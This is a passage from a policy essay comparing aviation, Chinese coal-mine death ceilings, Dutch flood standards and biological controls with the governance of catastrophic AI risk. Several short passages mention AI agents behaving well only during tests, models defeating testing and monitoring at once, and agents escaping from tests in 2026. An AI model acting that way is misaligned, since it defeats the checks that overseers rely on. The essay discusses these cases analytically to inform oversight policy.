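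An AI company might argue that if testing and monitoring each miss a dangerous model one time in ten, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But that calculation assumes the two failures are independent. A model that recognises when people are watching it could defeat both at once, just as one wave flooded several generators.

Other parts of the nuclear experience apply poorly to AI. Reactors are at a few dozen known sites in each of these countries, take years to build and cannot start without a licence. China could suspend approvals for 19 months with little disruption because dozens of reactors were already under construction. In AI, 19 months spans several generations of models, and developers in most countries do not need permission to train one. State-owned companies run China's reactors, whereas private firms lead frontier AI. The largest computing clusters are the nearest equivalent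 to reactor sites because they are few and hard to hide, but a trained model can be copied elsewhere as a file.

Engineers also understand reactor physics well enough to calculate how much heat the fuel will produce an hour after shutdown, even if they disagree about whether a pump will work. Nobody can similarly calculate what an AI agent will do when it gains new abilities, so a risk assessment in Rasmussen's style would have far less to build on.

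Finally, governments have been able to learn from meltdowns. The NRC became much stricter after Three Mile Island, and Japan and China tightened their controls after Fukushima. A bounded loss of control over AI might also lead to tighter regulation, but a strict one would be permanent.

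## Aviation, Chinese coal mining and Dutch sea defences

Learning from accidents works best when they are frequent enough to show a pattern and small enough to survive. Aviation and coal mining met both conditions. Airliners crashed often enough for investigators to find the causes one by one, and Chinese mines killed so many people that officials could set yearly targets for the number of deaths. But the sea breaks through Dutch defences so rarely that engineers have to plan for storms nobody has seen. Economic growth was a goal in all three cases, but only the Dutch had to pay for safety without regular accidents to guide them.

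### How flying became safer

Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, and flying became far less dangerous over roughly the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide chance of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. With as many passengers as in 2019, the older rate would mean nearly 13,000 deaths a year and the newer rate about 330.

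Much of the improvement came from investigating crashes and changing aircraft, training and procedures afterwards. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes. It has been fully independent of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), since 1975. The board cannot write rules, but it can publicly blame the FAA for a crash.

Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning on to other airlines. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential reports of such mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA normally waives penalties for accidental violations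 that pilots report promptly.

### The FAA's duty to promote flying

Under a 1958 law, the FAA had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe, a dual mandate like that of the early American nuclear regulator. The conflict between the two duties became a public issue in May 1996, when a fire in the cargo hold brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed 110 people. ValuJet was a new low-fare airline that had grown from two planes to about 50 in less than three years. Three months before the crash, some FAA staff had suggested making it requalify for its operating certificate.

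The NTSB had recommended fire detectors and extinguishers for such cargo holds after a fire in 1988. The FAA refused in 1993 because it thought the costs would exceed the benefits. The NTSB later concluded that the equipment would probably have prevented the ValuJet crash, and the FAA then made it compulsory.

Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's statutory duties that October, but the law still required the agency to encourage civil aviation. The legislators who drafted the final text said they were mainly addressing public perceptions and did not expect the FAA to reorganise. Flying had also been getting safer for decades under the old mandate, so the change can explain little of the trend.

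### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX showed that a regulator can lose its independence in other ways. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve much of an aircraft's design on its behalf, because they know the design best and the agency could never hire enough engineers to check everything. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. But Boeing had put an MCAS failure in a less serious category because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it.

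Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years for several decades, if nobody fixed it. At that rate, letting the model fly for a few more months while Boeing rewrote the software may have looked like a small risk. In March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed two days later. US airlines could not fly it for 20 months,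 and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion.

AI regulators face the same shortage of expertise. Delegating tests to a developer makes sense when its staff understand the model best. But the developer should not also decide how serious a failure would be, because that decision determines how much testing the model gets.

Good data do not guarantee action either. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in just over three years, 85 of them dangerously close, but nobody had decided how many would be enough to close the helicopter route.

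### Chinese coal and the death ceilings

Chinese coal mines reported almost 7,000 deaths in 2002. Most occurred in small mines run by towns and villages, which produced about a third of the coal. Local governments depended on those mines for jobs and taxes, and several thousand officials later admitted to owning stakes in mines. China then greatly reduced the reported death toll while nearly tripling coal output.

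| Year | Coal output, billion tonnes | Reported deaths | Deaths per million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 1.4 | 6,995 | 4.9 |
| 2012 | 3.7 | 1,384 | 0.37 |
| 2018 | 3.7 | 333 | 0.09 |
| 2021 | 4.1 | 178 | 0.04 |
| 2022 | 4.6 | 245 | 0.05 |

In 2004 China's central government began to give each province yearly "death ceilings" for coal mining and other accidents. Officials who exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion, however well the local economy was doing. On paper, this was a hard constraint in a system that otherwise rewarded growth.

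In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared each province's ceilings under the programme with the deaths it reported. In every category of accident, they found many totals just below the ceiling and very few just above it. If a province with a ceiling of 100 deaths reports honestly, a total of 102 should be about as likely as a total of 98.

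The sharp drop at the ceiling suggests that some officials manipulated the figures. An honest official could produce some of this pattern by closing risky mines in December, when the total is near the limit. But nobody can control the number of deaths that precisely, since the next explosion might kill two miners or 20.

Reported deaths also fell further in provinces that applied similar incentives to city officials. This could mean that mayors made workplaces safer or that more people had a reason to hide deaths, and the reported totals alone can't show which. Fisman and Wang also checked whether officials inflated their figures to keep future targets easy, since a low death toll usually led to a lower ceiling the next year. They found no sign of this.

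Some mine owners did conceal accidents. After an explosion killed 35 people at a mine in Hebei province in 2008, the owners moved bodies, destroyed evidence and bribed journalists, and kept the disaster quiet for almost three months.

Even so, hidden deaths cannot explain most of the decline. At the 2002 death rate, coal mining in China would have killed about 20,000 people in 2021, so officials would have had to hide more than 99% of the deaths. If the 2002 figure was complete and mines reported only one death in ten in 2021, the true toll would be 1,780, or 0.43 per million tonnes, still 91% below the 2002 rate. There were also good physical reasons for the death rate to fall. China closed most of its small mines, cutting the total number of mines from about 25,000 in 2005 to fewer than 5,000 in 2020, and the remaining mines used more machinery and better gas drainage.

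Those changes also made mining more productive, so safety and growth conflicted less than they might have. The ceilings probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the decline they caused, because they took effect at the same time as the closures.

In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised governments to put themselves in the position of the inspector they want to motivate. Given strong incentives, an inspector may both improve safety and manipulate the figures. The Chinese system punished officials for the deaths they reported, whereas American aviation protects pilots who report mistakes. A government that set a ceiling on AI incidents would probably get fewer of the reports it most needs, those of agents escaping from tests.

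A death ceiling is also useless against a rare catastrophe, because an official who does nothing will probably still meet a target of zero.

### The flood of 1953

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke through Dutch sea defences in 67 places. It killed more than 1,800 people, flooded over 150,000 hectares and caused damage worth roughly a tenth of the country's yearly output. Dutch engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record, and the 1953 flood was much higher.

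The Dutch had some warning that the old method was unsafe. As van Dantzig (1956) recounts in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the engineer Wemelsfelder had shown in 1939 that high tides became steadily less frequent as their height increased, with no sign of a maximum height. A government committee agreed the next year that there was no practical upper limit. Every dike therefore had some chance of failing, and somebody had to decide how small that chance should be.

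After the flood the government appointed a Delta Commission, which asked the mathematician David van Dantzig to help answer that question. He treated it as a problem of finding the lowest total cost. Higher dikes cost more to build but reduce the losses from future floods.

### The best chance of a flood

Suppose engineers raise a dike by X metres. In the simplest version of the model, the yearly chance that the sea comes over the top falls from p₀ to

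p = p₀ × e^(−aX)

Here a is the rate at which extra height reduces the chance of a flood. Each flood destroys everything behind the dike, worth V. That value grows at a rate g as the country gets richer, and the government discounts future losses at a rate d. The expected losses from all future floods are then worth

p × V ÷ (d − g)

Each extra metre of dike costs k and reduces those losses at the rate a. It is worth building higher until the cost of a little more height equals the losses it prevents:

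k = a × p × V ÷ (d − g)

Rearranging this gives the best yearly chance of a flood:

p = k(d − g) ÷ (aV)

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* lists the figures that the Delta Commission used for South Holland, the country's economic centre. Each metre of dike cost 40.1 million guilders, a flood would destroy 24.2 billion guilders' worth of property, and a was about 3.03 per metre. The difference between the discount rate and growth was 1.5%. So:

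40.1 million × 1.5% ÷ (3.03 × 24.2 billion) = about 1 in 122,000 a year

The commission rounded its answer to 1 in 125,000. The effect of growth is easiest to see with the discount rate fixed, here at 3.5%, the bottom of van Dantzig's range.

| Growth of the value at risk | Best yearly chance of a flood | Best dike height |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 52,000 | 5.55 m |
| 1% | 1 in 73,000 | 5.66 m |
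| 2% | 1 in 122,000 | 5.83 m |
| 3% | 1 in 366,000 | 6.19 m |

A country that expects to grow faster should therefore choose a stricter standard, because its dikes will protect more wealth. This gives a development-first government a reason to want more protection if it believes its own growth forecasts.

The stricter standard is also cheap. Going from no growth to 2% growth makes the best standard more than twice as strict, but adds only 28 centimetres to the dike's height, because every 76 centimetres makes a flood ten times less likely. At the commission's prices, the extra height costs about 11 million guilders, around 5% of the whole project.

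This also means that mistakes about the loss have a limited effect on the dike's recommended height. Van Dantzig did not know how to value human lives, the shock to society, or a flood so large that the country could not recover the land. He suggested multiplying the material loss by some factor and argued that the responsible authorities, rather than scientists, should choose the factor. Doubling the loss adds only 23 centimetres to the dike, so people who disagreed about the value of a life could still agree on roughly how high to build.

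### Where the calculation went wrong

*Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) called Van Dantzig's solution for a growing economy "incomplete and wrong". Van Dantzig allowed for all future growth in the first round of building and assumed that later generations would only offset sinking land and rising water. But those generations will have more to protect, and they can build higher dikes then.

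Eijgenraam's solution keeps the expected yearly loss, p × V, within a fixed range, so if the value behind a dike (V) doubles, the chance of a flood (p) has to halve. In van Dantzig's formula, the optimal chance of a flood falls to zero as economic growth approaches the discount rate, which would require an infinitely high dike. Dutch growth came close to that rate over the next 50 years, averaging about 3.8% a year against the 4% discount rate in Eijgenraam's recalculation.

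The two methods give similar answers for the first round of building. With van Dantzig's most cautious figures, his formula gives a dike increase of 244 centimetres and Eijgenraam's gives 236. They differ mainly in later rounds, when Eijgenraam would add 129 centimetres every 73 years and van Dantzig only 75 centimetres every 75 years.

The government chose a weaker standard than either. Dikes in South Holland had to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. The commission guessed that a well-built dike would usually survive such a level and that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than the one in 10,000 years people often cite. That guess turned 1 in 10,000 into the calculated 1 in 125,000. Van Dantzig was still very disappointed, because the law set the design water level at Hook of Holland at 5 metres and he had recommended 6.

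The guess was too optimistic because the commission had considered only water coming over the top. Dikes can also collapse when water soaks into them or flows underneath. TU Delft notes that river dikes designed for a 1 in 1,250 water level often turned out to have a failure probability of around 1 in 100 a year. An AI safety test could mislead a government in the same way if it measured the risk from one cause of disaster very precisely but left out a more likely one.

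### The standards since 2017

The Dutch replaced the old standards in January 2017. The new ones limit the probability of a flood from any cause, and engineers set them separately for each stretch of dike. According to the Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017), nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood:

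chance of a flood × chance of dying in it × share of people who have not left in time ≤ 1 in 100,000

If 1% of the people caught in a flood would die and nobody can leave beforehand, the dike may fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. In a small, deep polder that fills quickly, 10% might die, so the limit is once in 10,000 years. This limit decides the standard for about a third of the dikes. Elsewhere, a cost-benefit calculation justifies a stricter standard. Six stretches also have standards that reflect the very large number of people who could die at once.

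Cost-benefit analysis alone would give poor areas with little property much less protection. The hard limit gives everyone a minimum level of safety, and the cost-benefit calculation shows where more is worth paying for. The calculation also accounts for growth, because it uses the population and economy expected in 2050.

Each stretch of dike has a legal limit on its flood probability and an "alert value" that is reached earlier. Once an inspection finds that the probability has passed the alert value, the dike's manager must tell the minister and can begin to plan repairs, ideally years before the dike reaches the legal limit. The trigger is well designed because it lets the authorities act on a measurement before a flood happens.

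Regional water authorities maintain most Dutch dikes. They have elected boards and raise their own taxes, so they do not have to compete with schools and hospitals for all their money every year. The national government and the water authorities each pay half the cost of strengthening the dikes.

Even this system is behind schedule. All the main defences are supposed to meet the new standards by 2050. After ten years, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that need strengthening were finished, the infrastructure minister reported in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026). To meet the deadline, the Dutch will have to work about twice as fast. The ministry's 2025 letter of the same title put the cost up to 2050 at €14–23 billion, with only about €12 billion available.

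The government also plans to relax some standards. For one stretch of the defences on the island of Terschelling, the permitted chance of a flood would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 a year. Officials now have better flood simulations and think islanders can reach safety more easily than they assumed in 2017. The limit on each person's chance of dying stays the same. The law requires a review every 12 years, so relaxing a standard that proved too strict is part of how the system should work.

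The Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year, about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation. The official who oversees the national programme wants at least 2%, according to Dutch News' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026). A rich country that wants growth will therefore pay a good deal to prevent a disaster most of its citizens have never experienced.

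### The three cases on the five tests

| Regime | Names the catastrophe | Gives it an owner | Sets a trigger | Lets the owner stop activity | Pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation since 1996 | Yes | The FAA, with the NTSB as independent investigator | Yes for certification, weaker for near misses | Yes, though it was slow in 2019 | Yes, but it relies on manufacturers' staff |
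| Chinese coal since 2004 | Yes, as a number of deaths | Local officials and national inspectors | Yes, the yearly ceiling, after people have died | Yes, and it closed thousands of mines | Partly |
| Dutch sea defences since 2017 | Yes | The water authorities and the infrastructure ministry | Yes, the alert value, before a flood | Seldom needed; mostly limits on building near dikes | Yes, but with a shortfall |

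The Dutch regime is the best of the three at acting before a disaster, but the fourth test is easier for it to pass. Dikes require money and land, but farms and factories can carry on as before. A regulator trying to prevent a loss of control over AI might have to stop the activity the government wants to encourage.

### Which case AI most resembles

Governments can investigate everyday AI harms, such as errors in medical chatbots, one by one and share what they learn, as they do with aircraft faults. A severe loss of control or an engineered pandemic is more like a North Sea flood, because the defences have to be ready before the first one happens.

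But the comparison is imperfect, mainly because the Dutch had far better evidence. Van Dantzig could draw on tide records going back to 1888, and the relation between height and frequency was regular enough to extend to storms nobody had seen. There is no similar record for loss of control. Nobody knows how much another billion dollars of safety research would cut the risk, which is the equivalent of a in the formula, so a government can't use the formula to calculate a standard for AI. Biological misuse is a little closer to the Dutch case. Outbreaks have a long history, and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute at least estimated that safeguards would cut the risk by about two-thirds.

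Unlike the sea, some AI threats can also adapt to the defences. A storm hits strong and weak dikes alike, but a terrorist can try several AI models and use the one with the weakest safeguards, and an AI agent may behave well only during tests.

Economic growth raises the damage from a flood but has little direct effect on how often storms come. With AI, the work that produces growth may also make the catastrophe more likely. Eijgenraam points out that a rising hazard has the same effect on expected losses as rising wealth. If the value at risk and the chance of disaster each grow by 2% a year, the expected loss grows by about 4% a year, and after 18 years a standard that was strict enough at first will be about half as strict as it should be. AI capabilities are changing much faster than that, so reviewing the standard every 12 years would be far too slow.

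Finally, Dutch dikes protect the people who pay for them, so there is little of the free-riding that weakens each government's reason to pay for AI safety.

The escapes of AI agents in 2026 gave governments a series of near misses, which the Dutch did not have before the 1953 flood. Near misses are most useful for the less severe kinds of loss of control, where the same faults might appear on a small scale first. Governments could collect confidential reports of them, as NASA does from pilots, and use them to set alert values for the next generation of models. A long run of harmless incidents would be weak evidence that a permanent loss of control is unlikely, much as the highest flood on record was a poor guide to how high the sea could rise.

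## Controls on dangerous biology, from recombinant DNA to gene synthesis

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Biologists set up safeguards even though the technique had harmed nobody and the risk could not be calculated. Governments now face a related danger from synthetic DNA, which AI may help people misuse. Even governments that resist limits on AI models have accepted some controls on synthetic DNA.

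### A pause, then graded rules

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as adding DNA from animal viruses to bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and scientists seem to have kept to it.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this idea into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. The lowest required good laboratory practice, and the highest required sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. The guidelines also banned a few experiments.

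The rules also required some experiments to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At one containment level, no more than 1 in 100 million cells could survive in natural conditions, so a spill of 10 billion cells would leave no more than about 100 alive. Researchers could follow these rules without agreeing on the probability of an epidemic.

Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Experiments on mice then showed that bacteria carrying the DNA of a tumour virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

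The industry grew quickly in the meantime. Genentech, founded in 1976, announced in 1978 that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Its share price more than doubled at one point on its first day of trading in 1980, and American regulators approved the insulin in 1982. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 while a panel of residents studied them, then allowed them under local safety rules. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

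The rules did burden researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England. But the burdens were temporary, because NIH could relax a containment level much more easily than Congress could have repealed a ban.

### Two complaints about Asilomar

James Watson signed the 1974 letter but later regretted it, believing the danger had been imaginary. The feared epidemic never came, even after scientists had done vast numbers of experiments under weaker rules. This is good evidence that ordinary experiments were safer than people had thought. It does not show that the pause was a mistake, because nobody had those results in 1974 and the pause lasted only seven months. Watson's complaint would be much stronger if NIH had kept the strictest rules for decades.

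Other critics objected that the scientists had regulated themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The scientists also chose which dangers to discuss, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. Containment rules protect people from accidents but do little to prevent deliberate misuse, and in the same years the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering.

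NIH also had something close to a dual mandate, since it funded the research it regulated. This did no obvious damage, perhaps because the hazard proved small. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have extended them to private companies, but passed none.

### How DNA screening works and what it costs

Laboratories can now order custom-made DNA from specialist companies. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of DNA orders back to that experiment. Private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s.

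A company that screens orders uses software to compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. It also confirms that the customer is real and has a legitimate use for the DNA. If either check raises doubts, a specialist reviews the order and may ask for documents. The company can then fill the order, or refuse it and alert the authorities.

Free software can do the first check, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy by staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. Checking a customer costs about $14.04 if a person does it and $1.18 with help from AI. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so the human check adds 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

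A British study cited by IFP found that mandatory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies a cost of about £60 million a year. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares three policies:

| Policy | Estimated benefit a year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
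| Screening as a condition of EU funding and public contracts | €1.1 billion |
| Mandatory screening across the EU | €4.6 billion |

Benefits rise faster than coverage because wider screening catches more dangerous orders and deters people from placing them. The totals depend on guesses about how often rare epidemics happen. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, commissioned the European study. The ranking of the three policies is probably more reliable than the totals.

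A rough check for the United States gives a similar answer. The American market for synthetic DNA was worth $1.6 billion in 2024, according to Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*. Suppose that screening costs 10% of sales, or $160 million a year. An outbreak as costly as Covid-19 would cost the country about $16 trillion, so screening pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one by

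$160 million ÷ $16 trillion = 0.001 percentage points

Defensible estimates of the risk of a major human-caused epidemic range from 0.2% to 1.5% a year. At the low end, screening would have to remove only a two-hundredth of the risk to be worthwhile. But many such epidemics would be much smaller than Covid-19. If the average loss were a hundredth as large, screening would have to remove half of the risk at the low end, or a fifteenth at the high end. The case for screening is therefore strong, but it depends on how bad the epidemics would be.

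Screening of gene synthesis orders is uneven. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. About a third of the world's roughly 200 gene synthesis companies are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU. Many suppliers in poorer countries have no legal duty to screen, as Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) note in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The gaps exist partly because a company that screens may lose sales to competitors that don't, which is why many suppliers have asked governments to make screening compulsory.

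### What the United States has carried out

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and for this rule to be enforced rather than left to suppliers' own assurances. It also called for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Two months earlier, President Trump had signed an order on biological research directing officials to rewrite two of the previous administration's policies, one on DNA purchases and one on risky experiments. The experiments included gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities such as spreading more easily.

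The results came late:

| Task in the May 2025 order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the policy on risky research | September 2025 | Issued on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late |
| Replace the rules on buying synthetic DNA | August 2025 | Issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late |
| Plan for screening outside federally funded work | – | The November policy "encourages" it but requires nothing |

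The older policy on risky research was due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The November policy on DNA is much stricter than what came before. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) notes that suppliers had mostly vouched for themselves. Suppliers to federally funded laboratories must now use screening tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) explains that a laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding at once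 and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

But the policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories. It corresponds to the middle option in the European study, which had about a quarter of the benefits of a general mandate. NIST's duties also depend on available funding. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The United States Introduces New Rules for Regulating Synthetic DNA") that Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the agency would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

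The July policy on risky research burdens science much more. It ends federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. An independent board, rather than the agency that funds the research, will review doubtful projects. Huxiu (2026), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* ("New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Divide Scientists"), reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, although about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too strictly.

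Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a bill by senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every company selling to American customers, with audits and test orders. Neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Congress passed a law on synthetic DNA in December 2025, but its purpose was to keep intelligence agencies from buying from certain Chinese suppliers.

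### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024. In February 2026 the science minister Lord Vallance told Parliament that the technology department was still monitoring how many companies followed it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). By August the government was considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). But Andy Burnham had just disbanded the department that published the guidance, which probably made it harder to turn the guidance into law.

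Screening in Europe is largely voluntary, but the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make it compulsory. IFP describes the rest of the act as largely deregulatory, so the Commission evidently did not think screening would undermine its plans for growth. New Zealand has also introduced screening legislation.

China's Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021. Its stated aims include protecting national security and promoting the healthy development of biotechnology. It sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations based in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must first register it or get it approved. Individuals may not buy or own equipment and biological materials on a control list. Rules in force since December 2023 add a second expert review for attempts to create new species that could seriously affect health or the environment.

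These controls on biology are binding, unlike China's guidance on catastrophic AI risks. However, the law imposes no general duty on companies to screen DNA orders. Some Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily, but Hovde and colleagues found only one that had declared it followed the American framework.

American buyers can influence foreign suppliers to some extent. IFP mentions a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the American market could spread screening without a treaty.

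### Why governments accept these controls

One explanation is that DNA screening is cheap, applies at a choke point and deals with a familiar hazard. All three points are true, but they are not equally convincing as explanations.

The low cost helps explain why screening has so many supporters. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a mandate, along with leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Supporting the mandate was easy for the AI companies because another industry would have to follow it. The DNA companies' support is more significant because the rule would apply to them, although it would also protect them from cheaper rivals that don't screen. Still, low cost alone was not enough to make governments require screening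 years ago, and the July policy on risky research came out first even though it placed a much heavier burden on scientists.

AI also has a narrow choke point, since fewer companies train frontier models than sell synthetic genes. The choke point therefore explains less of the difference between the two fields than it seems to. A government may give up more by using it in AI. Screening blocks a few gene orders and lets the rest through, but a rule that blocks a dangerous model may remove a company's main product from the market.

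Familiarity probably matters more. Governments have lived through Covid-19 and have long kept lists of dangerous pathogens, so officials can tell a supplier what to look for. AI has no equally settled list of dangerous behaviours. Suspicion that Covid-19 came from a laboratory also gave American politicians a reason to restrict risky research, whatever the truth about its origin.

The usual explanation also leaves out the power of grants. The White House can attach conditions to research money without a new law, and both of its 2026 policies work this way. Such conditions would give it little leverage over most frontier AI companies, which do not depend on federal research grants. The NIH guidelines had the same limit in 1976, and Congress still has not removed it.

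### Whether the choke point will last

Open-weight AI models make DNA screening more important, because nobody can recall a released model or make every user keep its safeguards. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools, AI systems that predict or design biological sequences, had safety measures in 2025. A government that wants open models can leave them unrestricted and control DNA synthesis, the step that turns a design into a physical object. The American plan does roughly this by promoting open models while tightening the rules on DNA purchases.

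Much therefore depends on this one defence. Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, could weaken it by replacing a small number of suppliers with thousands of users. Under the November policy, new machines sold to federally funded laboratories must run only jobs that a verified screening tool has authorised. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned that the policy does not cover machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back old machines but does not require them to.

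Few such machines are in use today, so controls would be much cheaper to build in now than to add later. Yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, could not find anyone working full-time on securing the machines. The three work for Sentinel Bio and have good reason to defend screening, but they accept that advances in AI and biology may make it less robust than they had hoped. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness as well, which would help in a natural or a deliberate epidemic.

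### The biological controls on the five tests

| Regime | Names the catastrophe | Gives it an owner | Sets a trigger | Lets the owner stop activity | Pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 1976 | Yes, the escape of a dangerous organism | NIH, which also funded the research | Yes, the type of experiment | Yes, for grant holders | Through NIH and universities |
| US policies of 2026 | Yes | NIST and the health department for DNA; a review board for research | Yes, a flagged order or a listed type of experiment | Yes, where federal money is involved | Only if NIST gets the money |
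| UK guidance | Yes | Unclear since the technology department closed | A flagged order, but voluntary | No | For monitoring, but not enforcement |
| EU Biotech Act | Yes, in the proposal | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| China's Biosecurity Law | Yes | Several ministries under a national coordinating body | Yes, the risk level of the research | Yes | Requires governments to budget for it |

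The American and Chinese controls do better on these tests than either country's AI plan. But they cover only biological misuse, and the American ones have only partly taken effect.

The oldest of these regimes, the NIH guidelines, may be the most useful model for addressing loss of control because it applied to experiments rather than products. Similar rules for AI would cover training and testing, when the break-ins of 2026 happened. A graded system could require ordinary security for testing a weak model, and a sealed network with independently checked connections for testing one that is good at hacking. Anthropic borrowed graded safety levels from biology in 2023, but it wrote the policy that uses them and can change it. A government could make following such levels a condition of receiving subsidised computing power, as NIH did with research grants, and relax them if the evidence proved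 as reassuring as it did for recombinant DNA.
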